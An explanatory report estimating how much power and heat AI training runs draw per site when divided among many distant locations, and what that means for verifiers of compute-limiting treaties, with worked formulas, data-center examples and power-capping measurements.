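# Power and heat signatures of AI training divided among many small sites

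## Power, heat and the visibility of a large training run

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Specialised chips pass text, images and other data through the model's parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers, and correct them slightly at every step until the model predicts the data well. The largest runs use tens of thousands of chips or more for months. They draw well over 100 megawatts (MW), which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) equates with the electricity supply of around 80,000 households. Almost all of that electricity leaves the building as heat.

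A large training run in one place is easy to notice. Someone has to supply the power, and the cooling equipment shows up in satellite images. Newer training methods let a developer divide one run among many distant sites. Each site is a building or container that holds part of the hardware, so it uses less power and gives off less heat. A verifier (a regulator, treaty body or state that checks for undeclared training) then has to work out how much of this evidence remains and whether it still differs from the traces of an ordinary building.

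### Why training takes thousands of chips and months

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The largest figure that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and hardware, gives for any run is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second, so a single chip would need about 8,000 years to complete the run. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, xAI used the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, which could finish in a month at top speed. In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, and at half of top speed the run would take two months.

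OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips of the generation before the H100. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives the duration as 90 to 100 days. The computation used in leading runs has since grown about fivefold a year. Developers have met most of that growth with more and faster chips, because they can extend runs only so far. Epoch AI finds that run length has grown only about 1.4-fold a year, and estimates that a run longer than about nine months doesn't make economic sense, since a rival who starts later gets better chips and better algorithms.

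### Power, energy and heat

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, measured in watt-hours. A site that draws 10 MW for 100 days uses 24,000 megawatt-hours, as do ten sites that each draw 1 MW over the same period. With given chips, the size of a training run roughly fixes the total energy, but the power drawn at each site depends on how the developer spreads the work. Each site's transformer has to carry that power, and its cooling system has to remove it as heat.

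Almost all the electricity that computing equipment draws becomes heat, because the equipment stores almost no energy and only a trace leaves as signals in cables. The heat comes from the chips and from the memory, power supplies and fans around them. AI equipment produces this heat in a small space. A cabinet-sized rack in a conventional data center commonly draws 10 kilowatts (kW), while *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) puts racks for the next generation of AI data centers at up to 130 kW.

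Heat at that density is hard to remove by blowing air, so operators pump liquid through metal plates on the chips. The liquid passes its heat to a water loop, which carries it out of the computer room. Outdoors, either an air-cooled chiller expels the heat with large fans or a cooling tower removes it by evaporating water. Both machines need open air, so they are placed beside the building or on the roof, where they are visible from overhead.

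### From computing capacity to megawatts

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment draws. A building also needs power for pumps, chillers, lighting and losses in its electrical gear. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead as the facility's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A site with 10 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.2 draws 12 MW and must shed 12 MW of heat.

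Zhang and colleagues calculate that current liquid cooling can reach a PUE of 1.07 to 1.08 where outdoor conditions make refrigeration unnecessary all year. Epoch AI's *Methodology* cites an average of 1.09 for Google's data centers in 2025 and an industry average of 1.44 for sites of 30 MW or more. Overhead rises above its average on hot afternoons, so for peak demand Epoch AI assumes a ratio of 1.2 at the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 elsewhere.

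Chips differ in speed, so a chip count is a poor measure of capacity. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent. A site's capacity in H100-equivalents is the combined peak speed of its chips in eight-bit operations, divided by the 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second of one H100. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, uses the rule of thumb that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw roughly 10 MW, or 1 kW each, and give off about 10 MW of heat.

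The true ratio depends on the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives about 130 MW for 100,000 actual H100s in their servers, and cites an improvement in computing per watt of about 1.6 times a year. The site figures below come from Epoch AI's survey of the largest AI data centers, except those for Shackelford County, which come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). The last column is calculated by division.

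| Hardware or site | H100-equivalents | IT power | kW per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 servers | 100,000 | 130 MW | 1.3 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 1.27 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 0.85 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 0.81 |
| Shackelford County, Texas (planned for 2028) | 4,200,000 | 1,400 MW | 0.33 |

Ten thousand H100-equivalents can therefore require 13 MW with older servers or a little over 3 MW with the hardware that developers expect to install by 2028, excluding cooling. A limit in megawatts allows more computing each year unless the verifier lowers it. The table shows capacity, but Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60 to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

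### Stargate Abilene

The campus near Abilene, Texas, that Oracle equips and OpenAI uses gives an idea of what an observer can see when the hardware is all in one place. It has eight buildings, each with about 103 MW of IT power, on 3.5 square kilometres of land. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the capital cost at $31.2 billion. With cooling and other overhead, the campus needs about 1.2 gigawatts (GW), a little more than Seattle's average demand.

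Epoch AI's analysts distinguish AI data centers from warehouses and factories by looking for a combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. Abilene has all of them on a large scale. Rows of rectangular chillers, each with 24 fans on top, flank the buildings. A gas-fired power plant stands beside the second building, with five turbines in place by September 2025 and five more under construction at that time. Crusoe (2025), which builds the campus, described the turbines as a backup supply, but by April 2026 Epoch AI listed both on-site gas and the grid as current power sources. A 200 MW substation served the first two buildings, and a second substation of 1 GW was nearly complete in January 2026.

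The campus took a long time to build. Satellite images show land clearing from May 2024. The first building was fully operational around late September 2025 and the sixth by September 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two followed at the start of November 2026. Around 3,000 people were working on the site in July 2025. Crusoe (2026) reports that the first two buildings took less than a year to build and energise, which it calls a record pace, so even a fast project gives an observer many months of images. The project also produced permit applications, building filings and statements to investors. Epoch AI was able to compare six separate estimates of the power per building, which fell between 139 and 190 MW, including overhead.

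Heat was a smaller part of the evidence. SynMax, a firm that sells satellite and drone monitoring, flew a thermal camera over the site and recorded warm cooling equipment at the first two buildings. It took this as proof that they were running. Epoch AI judged whether they were running partly from simpler signs, such as whether the cars outside were parked in neat rows or among construction vehicles.

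### Distributed and low-communication training

Developers put so many chips together because the standard training method needs fast connections. Groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different data. After every step, all groups average their corrections and apply the same result before continuing, so one slow connection holds up the whole run. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), an account of work at Google DeepMind, reports that this would take 198 gigabits per second of bandwidth across eight data centers in a simulation. Companies with very fast links can use this method over some distance. Kryś and colleagues say that GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 were each trained across several data centers. They call this distributed training, which they define as one run at several distant sites under a single coordinator.

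Low-communication training lets sites exchange data less often. In DiLoCo, the best-known method, each site trains its own full copy of the model alone for a fixed number of steps, then calculates how far its parameters have moved since the last exchange. The sites average these movements, a second optimisation step applies the average to the shared model, and every site resumes from the result. In the simulation where the standard method needed 198 gigabits per second, a newer version that exchanges the model piece by piece needed 0.84. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, had sites exchange each piece once every 24 steps and matched the quality of ordinary training in models of up to 9 billion parameters. The Google team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of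 2 to 5 gigabits per second. These models are small compared with the leading ones, and each site still has to hold a complete copy, which limits how small a site can be. The method also does not save computation, as Kryś and colleagues stress, so the chips and their electricity use are spread over more sites rather than reduced.

### Why verifiers need to find the sites

Commercial developers have had little need to spread their hardware across many sites. Epoch AI expected single-site training to remain the norm for the next two years or so, because the largest data centers are growing fast enough to hold the largest runs. But the possibility of dividing a run among small sites matters to people drafting rules, since many proposals for limiting AI development assume that large computing sites can be found.

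The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is among the strictest proposed. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP upward, and prohibit any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Governments would first have to locate existing chips through supply-chain records, power monitoring, inspections, whistleblowers and other means. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight similar proposals, of which six include satellite surveillance and five include power monitoring. Four set a threshold for a ban, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents running at half of top speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours, so the stricter rules apply to sites about a hundredth the size of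 Abilene.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into controlling the chips in known facilities, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden capacity. They conclude that finding hidden capacity is the first of these to fail as sites shrink. They judge that satellites reliably find facilities above 10 MW and may miss smaller ones, but they caution that this figure rests on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Epoch AI's survey, which relies on public information and commercial imagery, covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of December 2026 (margin of error 30 to 79%). The survey concentrates on the biggest sites, so the capacity it leaves out does not show how much a determined search would miss. Epoch AI warns, however, that the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount.

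### Detection and identification

Finding a training run can mean detection or identification. Detection means that an instrument or a record registers a signal, such as a load on a power line or a warm patch on a roof. Identification means showing that AI training caused the signal.

A utility could not overlook a steady 10 MW load, because it has to deliver the power and bill for it. But cryptocurrency mines, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital campuses also draw power on that scale around the clock, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the size of a load cannot by itself identify a facility as AI. The images of Abilene show a very large data center, but the names of Oracle and OpenAI came from company announcements, and Epoch AI notes that the user of many other sites remains unknown. An observer also cannot tell from chillers and substations whether the chips inside are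 training a new model or answering customers' questions with a finished one.

Dividing a training run among many sites makes it harder to detect and to identify, though not at the same rate. Detection fails when an instrument cannot separate the signal from noise, which a better or closer instrument may fix. Identification fails when too many ordinary buildings give off the same signal. An electricity meter registers a 100 kW site, which has room for about 100 H100-equivalents, as easily as it registers a supermarket. But millions of mid-size commercial customers have loads of roughly that size, and a more accurate meter would not reduce the number of candidates.

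## How much power each site draws when a run is divided

A 100 kW site can power and cool about 70 H100s, and a run the size of Grok 4's used the equivalent of about 100,000. The power each site draws depends mostly on the size of the run and the number of sites. A short formula combines these two with the efficiency of the chips, the cooling and the links between sites.

### From operations to kilowatts

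The calculation starts with energy. A run of C operations, on equipment that performs e useful operations per joule, takes C / e joules (one joule is one watt for one second). Dividing the run among distant sites wastes some of the work. If only a fraction η (the Greek letter eta) of the efficiency remains, the energy rises to C / (η × e). Cooling and other overhead multiply this by the PUE. Dividing by the duration T gives the average power of the whole run, and dividing by the number of sites N gives the power of each site, if all are equal:

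P = PUE × C / (η × e × N × T)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| P | average power of one site, in watts | 0.4 million (0.4 MW) |
| PUE | total energy divided by computing energy | 1.08 |
| C | size of the run, in FLOP | 10²⁶ |
| η | share of efficiency kept after distribution | 1 |
| e | useful FLOP per joule of IT energy | 3.1 × 10¹¹ |
| N | number of sites | 100 |
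| T | duration, in seconds | 8.64 × 10⁶ (100 days) |

The definition of e counts only useful operations because chips never train at their advertised speed. The example assumes that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak with 16-bit numbers. The 16-bit peak is half the 8-bit peak. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives a range of 17 to 55% of peak for past training runs of notable models.

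### A worked example

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is about a fifth the size of Grok 4's training run. Finishing it in 100 days requires 1.16 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, which takes about 29,000 H100s. Each H100 and its share of the server draw 1.3 kW, and a PUE of 1.08 brings this to 1.4 kW. The whole run therefore draws about 40 MW and uses about 97,000 megawatt-hours.

The figure of 1.4 kW per chip is close to that of a real site. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts xAI's Colossus at 300 MW for 200,000 chips in March 2025, or 1.5 kW per chip. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the AI chips themselves account for only about 40% of the power in an AI data center, so a verifier who added up the chips' power ratings would miss more than half of a site's load.

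If the run is divided equally among 100 sites, each site has about 290 chips and draws 0.4 MW. If distribution wastes half the work (η = 0.5), the developer needs 58,000 chips to finish on time, and each site draws 0.8 MW. In practice, sites are rarely equal, and the largest one gives a verifier the strongest signal.

Multiplying both sides of the formula by N gives the total power of all the sites, and N cancels from the right-hand side. Dividing a run therefore lowers the power each site draws without lowering the total. In practice it usually raises the total, because η falls and small sites tend to have a worse PUE. Doubling T halves the total power but leaves the energy unchanged.

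Power is also proportional to C, so the example can be scaled to runs of other sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten found ban thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP in treaty proposals. Over 100 days on the same hardware, a 10²⁷ FLOP run draws about 400 MW across all sites, and a 10²⁴ FLOP run draws 0.4 MW.

### The largest runs of 2026

Developers publish little about their largest runs, but their power can be roughly estimated from chip counts. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 chips. Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that these were Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. Epoch AI puts a rack of 72 such chips at 132 kW and adds 10% for other computing equipment, which comes to about 2 kW per chip. Astra's training therefore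 drew at least 200 MW of IT power, or about 240 MW for the whole site at a PUE of 1.2.

OpenAI has not disclosed how many operations the run took or how long it lasted. If 100,000 chips ran for 100 days at 30% of their eight-bit peak, they performed about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than twice as many as Grok 4's training took. Grok 4 was trained on 100,000 chips, which needed about 150 MW at 1.5 kW each.

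A 1 GW run would use most of the capacity of the largest existing campus, New Carlisle in Indiana, which can draw about 1.2 GW including overhead. That figure is an upper limit for any run there because, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, operators can split a campus among many jobs and users. The figure is also uncertain, since about 80% of Epoch AI's estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

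No developer has 10 GW yet. Elon Musk told SpaceX employees that the data centers of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) would reach 10 GW by the end of 2027, up from 1.4 GW at Memphis and Southaven, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *SpaceXAI已建成“全球最强AI训练集群”，马斯克称明年规模再扩大约10倍* (2026). The largest campus now planned, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, would have about 2.3 GW of IT power in 2028, so a 10 GW run would have to use several campuses.

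The table shows the average power of each site when equal sites share the total. It leaves out any loss from distribution.

| Total power | Comparable run or facility | 10 sites | 100 sites | 1,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | a quarter of the worked example | 1 MW | 100 kW | 10 kW |
| 100 MW | Grok 4 (about 150 MW), GPT-6 Astra (240 MW or more) | 10 MW | 1 MW | 100 kW |
| 1 GW | all of New Carlisle (about 1.2 GW) | 100 MW | 10 MW | 1 MW |
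| 10 GW | SpaceXAI's planned total for the end of 2027 | 1 GW | 100 MW | 10 MW |

A site drawing 1 MW could account for a tenth of a 10 MW run or a thousandth of a 1 GW run, so a verifier who finds only that site doesn't know how large the run is.

### A 10 GW run over 23 sites

The most detailed public design for a divided run uses very large sites. In an Epoch AI study of decentralized training, Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov asked whether developers could get around the shortage of places that can supply several gigawatts. They chose 23 gas-fired power plants with spare capacity in the eastern United States and imagined a data center near each one. The spare capacity ranges from 307 MW at a plant in Illinois to 779 MW at one in Maryland, and totals 10 GW.

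That would power about 51,000 racks, or 3.7 million chips. At 30% of peak speed, the chips could complete 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4. The design uses the standard training method, in which sites exchange updates after every step. Each site receives data in proportion to its capacity, so large and small sites finish each step together.

Each step takes about five seconds. Sevilla and Troynikov allowed a quarter of a second for the sites to exchange data, which adds at most 5 days to a 100-day run and keeps η at 0.95 or higher. The developer accepts the delay instead of adding chips, so the power at each site stays the same. To exchange the data in that time, the sites need a 4,800 km ring of dedicated fiber that carries 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that this network would cost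 $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

The average site in this design draws about 435 MW, more than a third of what the whole Abilene campus needs and about a thousand times the 0.4 MW of the worked example. Both designs count as distributed training, but they pose very different problems for a verifier, because a 435 MW data center would show the same signs of construction, power supply and cooling as Abilene.

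Commercial developers have good reasons to choose larger sites, since they divide a run to find enough power and a few hundred megawatts is often available in one place. Sevilla and Troynikov expect companies to use a single campus where they can, and sites of hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts for runs above 10 GW. A run over 1,000 or more sites would need other ways to handle bandwidth and delay, and they see little benefit in it except perhaps concealment. A verifier who found hundreds of small linked sites would therefore have reason to ask why the owner built them that way.

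### Whether each part is still too big to hide

Some researchers argue that splitting a leading training run among sites makes little difference to governments, because each part would still be conspicuous. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* sets out this case, drawing on the compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz. Only around a dozen companies own enough data centers for a leading run, even across several locations, so a government has few companies to watch. Each data center would be too big to keep secret. A developer that made the sites small enough to hide would still have to lay large amounts of fiber between them, and that construction would be easy to track.

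Dividing a run among more sites can weaken the point about size, but not the point about ownership, which depends on total power. The article assumes that leading runs will need 5 GW by 2030. A dozen sites would then draw over 400 MW each, and even 100 sites would draw 50 MW each, well above the 10 MW at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable. The point about size therefore holds for runs that large. It also holds for GPT-6 Astra's training if divided among ten sites, at 24 MW each, but 100 sites would draw only 2.4 MW each. In the worked example, even ten sites would draw only 4 MW each.

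In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart reach the opposite conclusion about a run on 100,000 H100s, divided among 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, similar to 5,500 American homes, which they think is too little for power use to reveal secret data centers. At the speed assumed in the worked example, the 100,000 chips would complete 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, nearly as much as Grok 4's training run.

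Transformer's article is mostly about companies, which buy chips openly and want the cheapest way to train, while Scher and Thiergart write about a state that wants to break a treaty and can afford to train inefficiently. They suggest that such a state would readily accept a 30% higher cost for the 20-site version. The table supports their view of site size, at least for runs of a few hundred megawatts or less.

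The fiber argument has also weakened. It applies to the standard training method, which requires the very large fiber ring in the 10 GW design. Low-communication training can use far slower connections, though it is less efficient.

### What slow links cost in energy

Part of the loss in η is waiting time. Prime Intellect used low-communication training over the internet for INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the sites trained separately for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates, so they were computing 84% of the time. Idle chips draw less power than busy ones, so the share of energy lost to waiting is smaller than the share of time. Newer methods avoid much of the wait by continuing to compute while they send updates.

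The other part is harder to eliminate through engineering. When sites train separately, their copies of the model diverge, and averaging them improves the model less than doing the same number of operations in one place. Using measurements by Charles and colleagues, Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the run's computation by a factor of 1.5. A simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as many operations to match a centralized run.

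The next table applies the same rate of loss, 1.5-fold for every eightfold increase in sites, to the 40 MW example. The duration stays at 100 days, so the developer makes up for the loss by using more chips.

| Sites | Operations needed | η | Total power | Power per site | Power per site without loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × | 1.00 | 40 MW | 40 MW | 40 MW |
| 10 | 1.6 × | 0.64 | 63 MW | 6.3 MW | 4 MW |
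| 100 | 2.5 × | 0.41 | 99 MW | 1 MW | 0.4 MW |
| 1,000 | 3.8 × | 0.26 | 156 MW | 160 kW | 40 kW |

At this rate, using ten times as many sites cuts each site's power about sixfold instead of tenfold and raises total power by more than half. With 1,000 sites, the developer would have to obtain about 110,000 H100s instead of 29,000 and pay for nearly four times as much electricity. A verifier who tracks chip sales or adds up electricity consumption over a region would therefore have more chips or consumption to detect, even though each individual site would be harder to spot.

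These figures are rough because they extrapolate from a measurement on eight sites to a thousand. The true loss may be smaller, since Google's newer method matched ordinary training in small models, and Scher and Thiergart's figure of 30% for 20 sites is well below the extrapolated 80%. The loss may also be larger, because no one has trained a leading model this way.

Actual training runs over the internet have been much smaller. By December 2025, the largest had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4. Spread over 100 days on the hardware of the worked example, these runs would draw 24 to 240 kW in total, which a single small building could supply. The largest active network at that time, Covenant AI's Templar, sustained 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. About 2,250 H100s could match that at the speed assumed here, drawing 3 MW in total.

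Epoch AI doesn't expect slow connections to stop runs divided among many sites from growing. The computation used in these runs has increased about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading runs. Epoch sees the supply of chips as the main obstacle, and doubts that networks of small contributors will catch up with leading runs this decade. That forecast is about volunteers and small companies, and a state that already owned the chips would not face the same obstacle.

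### Cooling overhead and better chips

PUE changes the result less than η does. Large operators design their own cooling and reach a PUE close to 1.1, while small-site owners usually buy standard equipment and get a higher PUE. If the PUE in the worked example rises from 1.08 to 1.4, the total rises from 40 to 53 MW, and each of the 100 sites draws 0.53 MW.

Better chips have a larger effect, and they make the verifier's job harder. On Grace Blackwell racks running at 30% of their eight-bit peak, the same run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 7,700 chips and 17 MW, less than half the power it needs on H100s. Each of 100 sites would draw 0.17 MW. Part of the gain comes from using eight-bit numbers, which let a chip do more operations for the same energy.

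Estimates of the long-term growth in computing per watt differ somewhat. Pilz and colleagues, who collected data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, found that it rose 34% a year in the leading systems, almost entirely because chips became more efficient. Epoch AI estimates roughly 40% a year. It also reports that since 2024 the record computing capacity of a single data center has doubled every seven months and the record power every ten, which implies a gain of about 43% a year. Scher and Thiergart give the highest figure, 60% a year.

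If computing efficiency improves 1.4-fold a year, the power needed for a given amount of computing halves in about two years. The 40 MW run would need about 20 MW after two years and 7.5 MW after five, or 75 kW at each of 100 sites.

The total power draw of leading runs has nevertheless grown, because developers have added computation faster than chips have become more efficient. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of the leading systems doubled every year, and they projected 9 GW for the largest in 2030. The total signal therefore gets stronger each year for a verifier who only wants to find the world's largest runs, but weaker for one who enforces a fixed limit in FLOP, since newer chips use less power for the same computation.

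A limit meant to stop models from reaching a certain level of ability is harder still to enforce, because developers also find ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that the number of operations needed falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024. Together with better chips, this cuts the power each site needs for a given level of ability about fourfold a year, even if the number of sites stays the same.

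## How a longer, slower run lowers the draw

The run in the worked example draws 40 MW only because it has to finish in 100 days. A longer run uses the same total energy, so tripling the duration to 300 days cuts the average power to a third, or about 13 MW. Each of the 100 sites then draws 0.13 MW instead of 0.4 MW.

Tripling the number of sites would have the same effect on power per site in the formula, but extra sites waste some of the computation, unlike extra days. The developer could instead use the extra time to run fewer sites, since 33 sites of 0.4 MW would also finish in 300 days. A verifier would then have a third as many sites to find, each as conspicuous as before. The total energy is the same in every case, so slowing down weakens evidence from instruments that measure power at a given moment more than evidence from records of consumption over the whole run.

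### Fewer chips or slower chips

The simplest way to slow a run is to use fewer chips. The example needs about 29,000 H100s to finish in 100 days and about 9,700 to finish in 300. Every chip still runs at full speed, so power falls in proportion. At the price of $25,000 per H100 assumed in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), the chips also cost less, about $240 million instead of $725 million. Where each site holds a full copy of the model, the site's memory limits the model's size. In Rahman's simulations, a site with 16 H100s trains a model of 91 billion parameters, far smaller than the best size for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

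The other way is to keep all the chips and run each at lower power. Operators can cap each chip's power draw or reduce its clock speed, the number of cycles it completes per second. At first, power falls faster than speed, because a slower chip can also run at a lower voltage. Wu, Chung and Chowdhury (2026) note in *Kareus* that dynamic power, the power that goes into actual work, grows roughly with the cube of clock speed. Moderate slowing therefore saves energy as well as power.

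Braga, Kemme and colleagues (2026) measured how clock speed affects training time and energy use in *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning*. They trained Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on A100 chips at clock speeds from 210 to 1,410 MHz. The chips used the least energy at 1,170 MHz, where training took 18% longer and used 22% less energy. Average power was therefore about a third lower. Below that speed, energy use rose again.

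Meta studied the same choice for a 150 MW data center with 83,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to project how training performance changes with the power cap. The table compares these projections with the A100 measurements. Most of the percentages are simple calculations from the published figures.

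| Setting | Chip power | Time for the same work | Chip energy for the same work | Energy of the whole cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, clock speed cut by 9% | −13% | +5% | −9% | not measured |
| A100, clock speed cut by 17% | −34% | +18% | −22% | not measured |
| GB200, cap cut from 1,200 to 1,000 W | −17% | +5% | −12% | −8% |
| GB200, cap cut from 1,200 to 900 W | −25% | +14% | −15% | −6% |

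The largest set of measurements comes from Emerald AI, a company that wants data centers to reduce their load when the grid is under strain. *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports 131 training runs on H200 chips with power caps between 200 and 700 W. Averaged over the caps, speed fell by a smaller percentage than chip power in every job. Dense models, which use all their parameters for every piece of text, benefited the least. For a typical dense model, cutting chip power by 30% reduces speed by about 24%, so the run takes 31% longer and the chips use only 8% less energy. Mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their parameters at a time, did somewhat better. A smaller set of runs on H100s gave similar results.

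### Why the savings stop

A chip also draws static power whenever it is on, whether or not it is computing. When Wu and colleagues trained a small model on 16 A100s, static power accounted for 20% of the chips' energy. Slowing the chips makes the run longer, so they draw static power for more time. At some clock speed, the extra static energy cancels the saving in dynamic energy.

The rest of the server adds to the fixed part. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) analysed measurements of a server with eight H100s, which drew 1.8 kW when idle and averaged 7.8 kW while training a language model. To triple the duration on the same servers without using more energy, the developer would have to bring the average down to 2.6 kW. Idle power would take up 1.8 kW of that, leaving 0.8 kW for computing at a third of full speed, whereas computing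 at full speed takes 6 kW. Each operation would have to use 60% less energy above the idle level, well beyond the savings in the table.

In the worked example, a site has about 36 such servers. With cooling, they draw about 70 kW when idle, more than half of the 0.13 MW the site would draw with a third of the chips at full speed. If the developer slowed all the chips instead, the site would probably draw more than 0.13 MW.

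The same measurements suggest that the example's assumption of 1.3 kW per H100 is somewhat high. That figure is close to the manufacturer's rating of 10.2 kW for an eight-GPU server, but the measured average is just under 1 kW per GPU. The 0.4 MW site might therefore draw as little as 0.3 MW, although network equipment outside the servers would add back some of the difference.

Fixed power also explains the last column of the table. In Meta's racks, the GPUs use just over 70% of the power, and much of the rest goes to processors, network equipment and fans whose draw hardly depends on the GPU cap. Lowering the cap from 1,000 to 900 W still saves GPU energy, but the whole cluster uses slightly more energy for the same work. Ardestani and colleagues found the best setting near 1,000 W and chose 1,020 W after measuring the installed racks.

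Very low power caps can make chips much less efficient. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, capped H100s and H200s at levels down to 200 W. Memory on both chips kept running at its normal frequency, so the power reduction had to come from the computing cores. At 200 W, the H200 lost efficiency sharply in matrix multiplication, the main operation in training. In a test that relied heavily on memory, it couldn't stay under the cap and drew about 250 W. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports an even steeper drop in efficiency for a trained model answering a single request on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Lowering the cap from 400 to 300 W made the model 3.1 times slower and raised the system's energy per unit of text 2.5-fold.

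Larger savings are possible where chips spend much of their time waiting. In *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026) studied a later stage of training in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores. When separate groups of H100s handled generation and learning, lower clock speeds saved up to 28% of GPU energy with almost no slowdown, because each group had been idling at full clock speed while the other worked. Much of the saving was lost at the lowest clock speeds.

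A verifier can expect power caps to lower a site's draw by perhaps a quarter or a third at a reasonable cost. A cut of two-thirds or more almost certainly means fewer chips per site and a longer run.

### The longest useful run

Epoch AI's limit of about nine months for a competitive run comes from a model in *The longest training run* by Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022). In the model, a developer has to finish by a fixed date and chooses when to buy chips and start. Starting later leaves less time for the run but lets the developer buy better chips.

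Suppose that the computing power a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g per year. A run that starts T years before the deadline has T years to compute, but its chips are worse than those on sale at the deadline by a factor of e^(−gT). The total computation is therefore proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is greatest when T = 1/g. Better algorithms and rising budgets also reward waiting, so their growth rates are added:

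T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here g_H, g_S and g_I are the growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, software (the efficiency of training algorithms) and investment in a single run. Each rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Rahman uses yearly growth factors of 1.37 for hardware, 3 for software and 3.5 for investment. Their logarithms are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, which add up to about 2.67, so the longest useful run is 1/2.67 = 0.375 years, or 4.5 months.

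The hardware and investment rates agree with recent data. Multiplied together, they imply that the computation in leading runs grows 4.8-fold a year, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives fivefold. The software rate is less certain. It comes from an Epoch AI study which found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months, or 5.3× to 1.8× a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about 3× a year, based on the falling price of running models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman works, gives a much higher estimate. It measures how quickly the computation needed to match an existing level of ability falls. At 60× a year, the limit would be only about two months.

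Whether to count investment is a matter of judgement. Epoch AI now leaves it out because developers can add newly bought chips during a run, so they have less reason to wait for a bigger budget. With hardware at 1.35× and software at 3×, this gives 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. But a developer who adds chips midway may still be tied to the algorithms chosen at the start. In May 2026 Epoch AI added a version of the 2022 model for this case, which gives a little over 6 months with Rahman's growth rates.

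The next table shows what these limits mean for the worked example with 100 sites, assuming full speed and no loss from distribution.

| Growth rates | Hardware | Software | Investment | Longest useful run | Power per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
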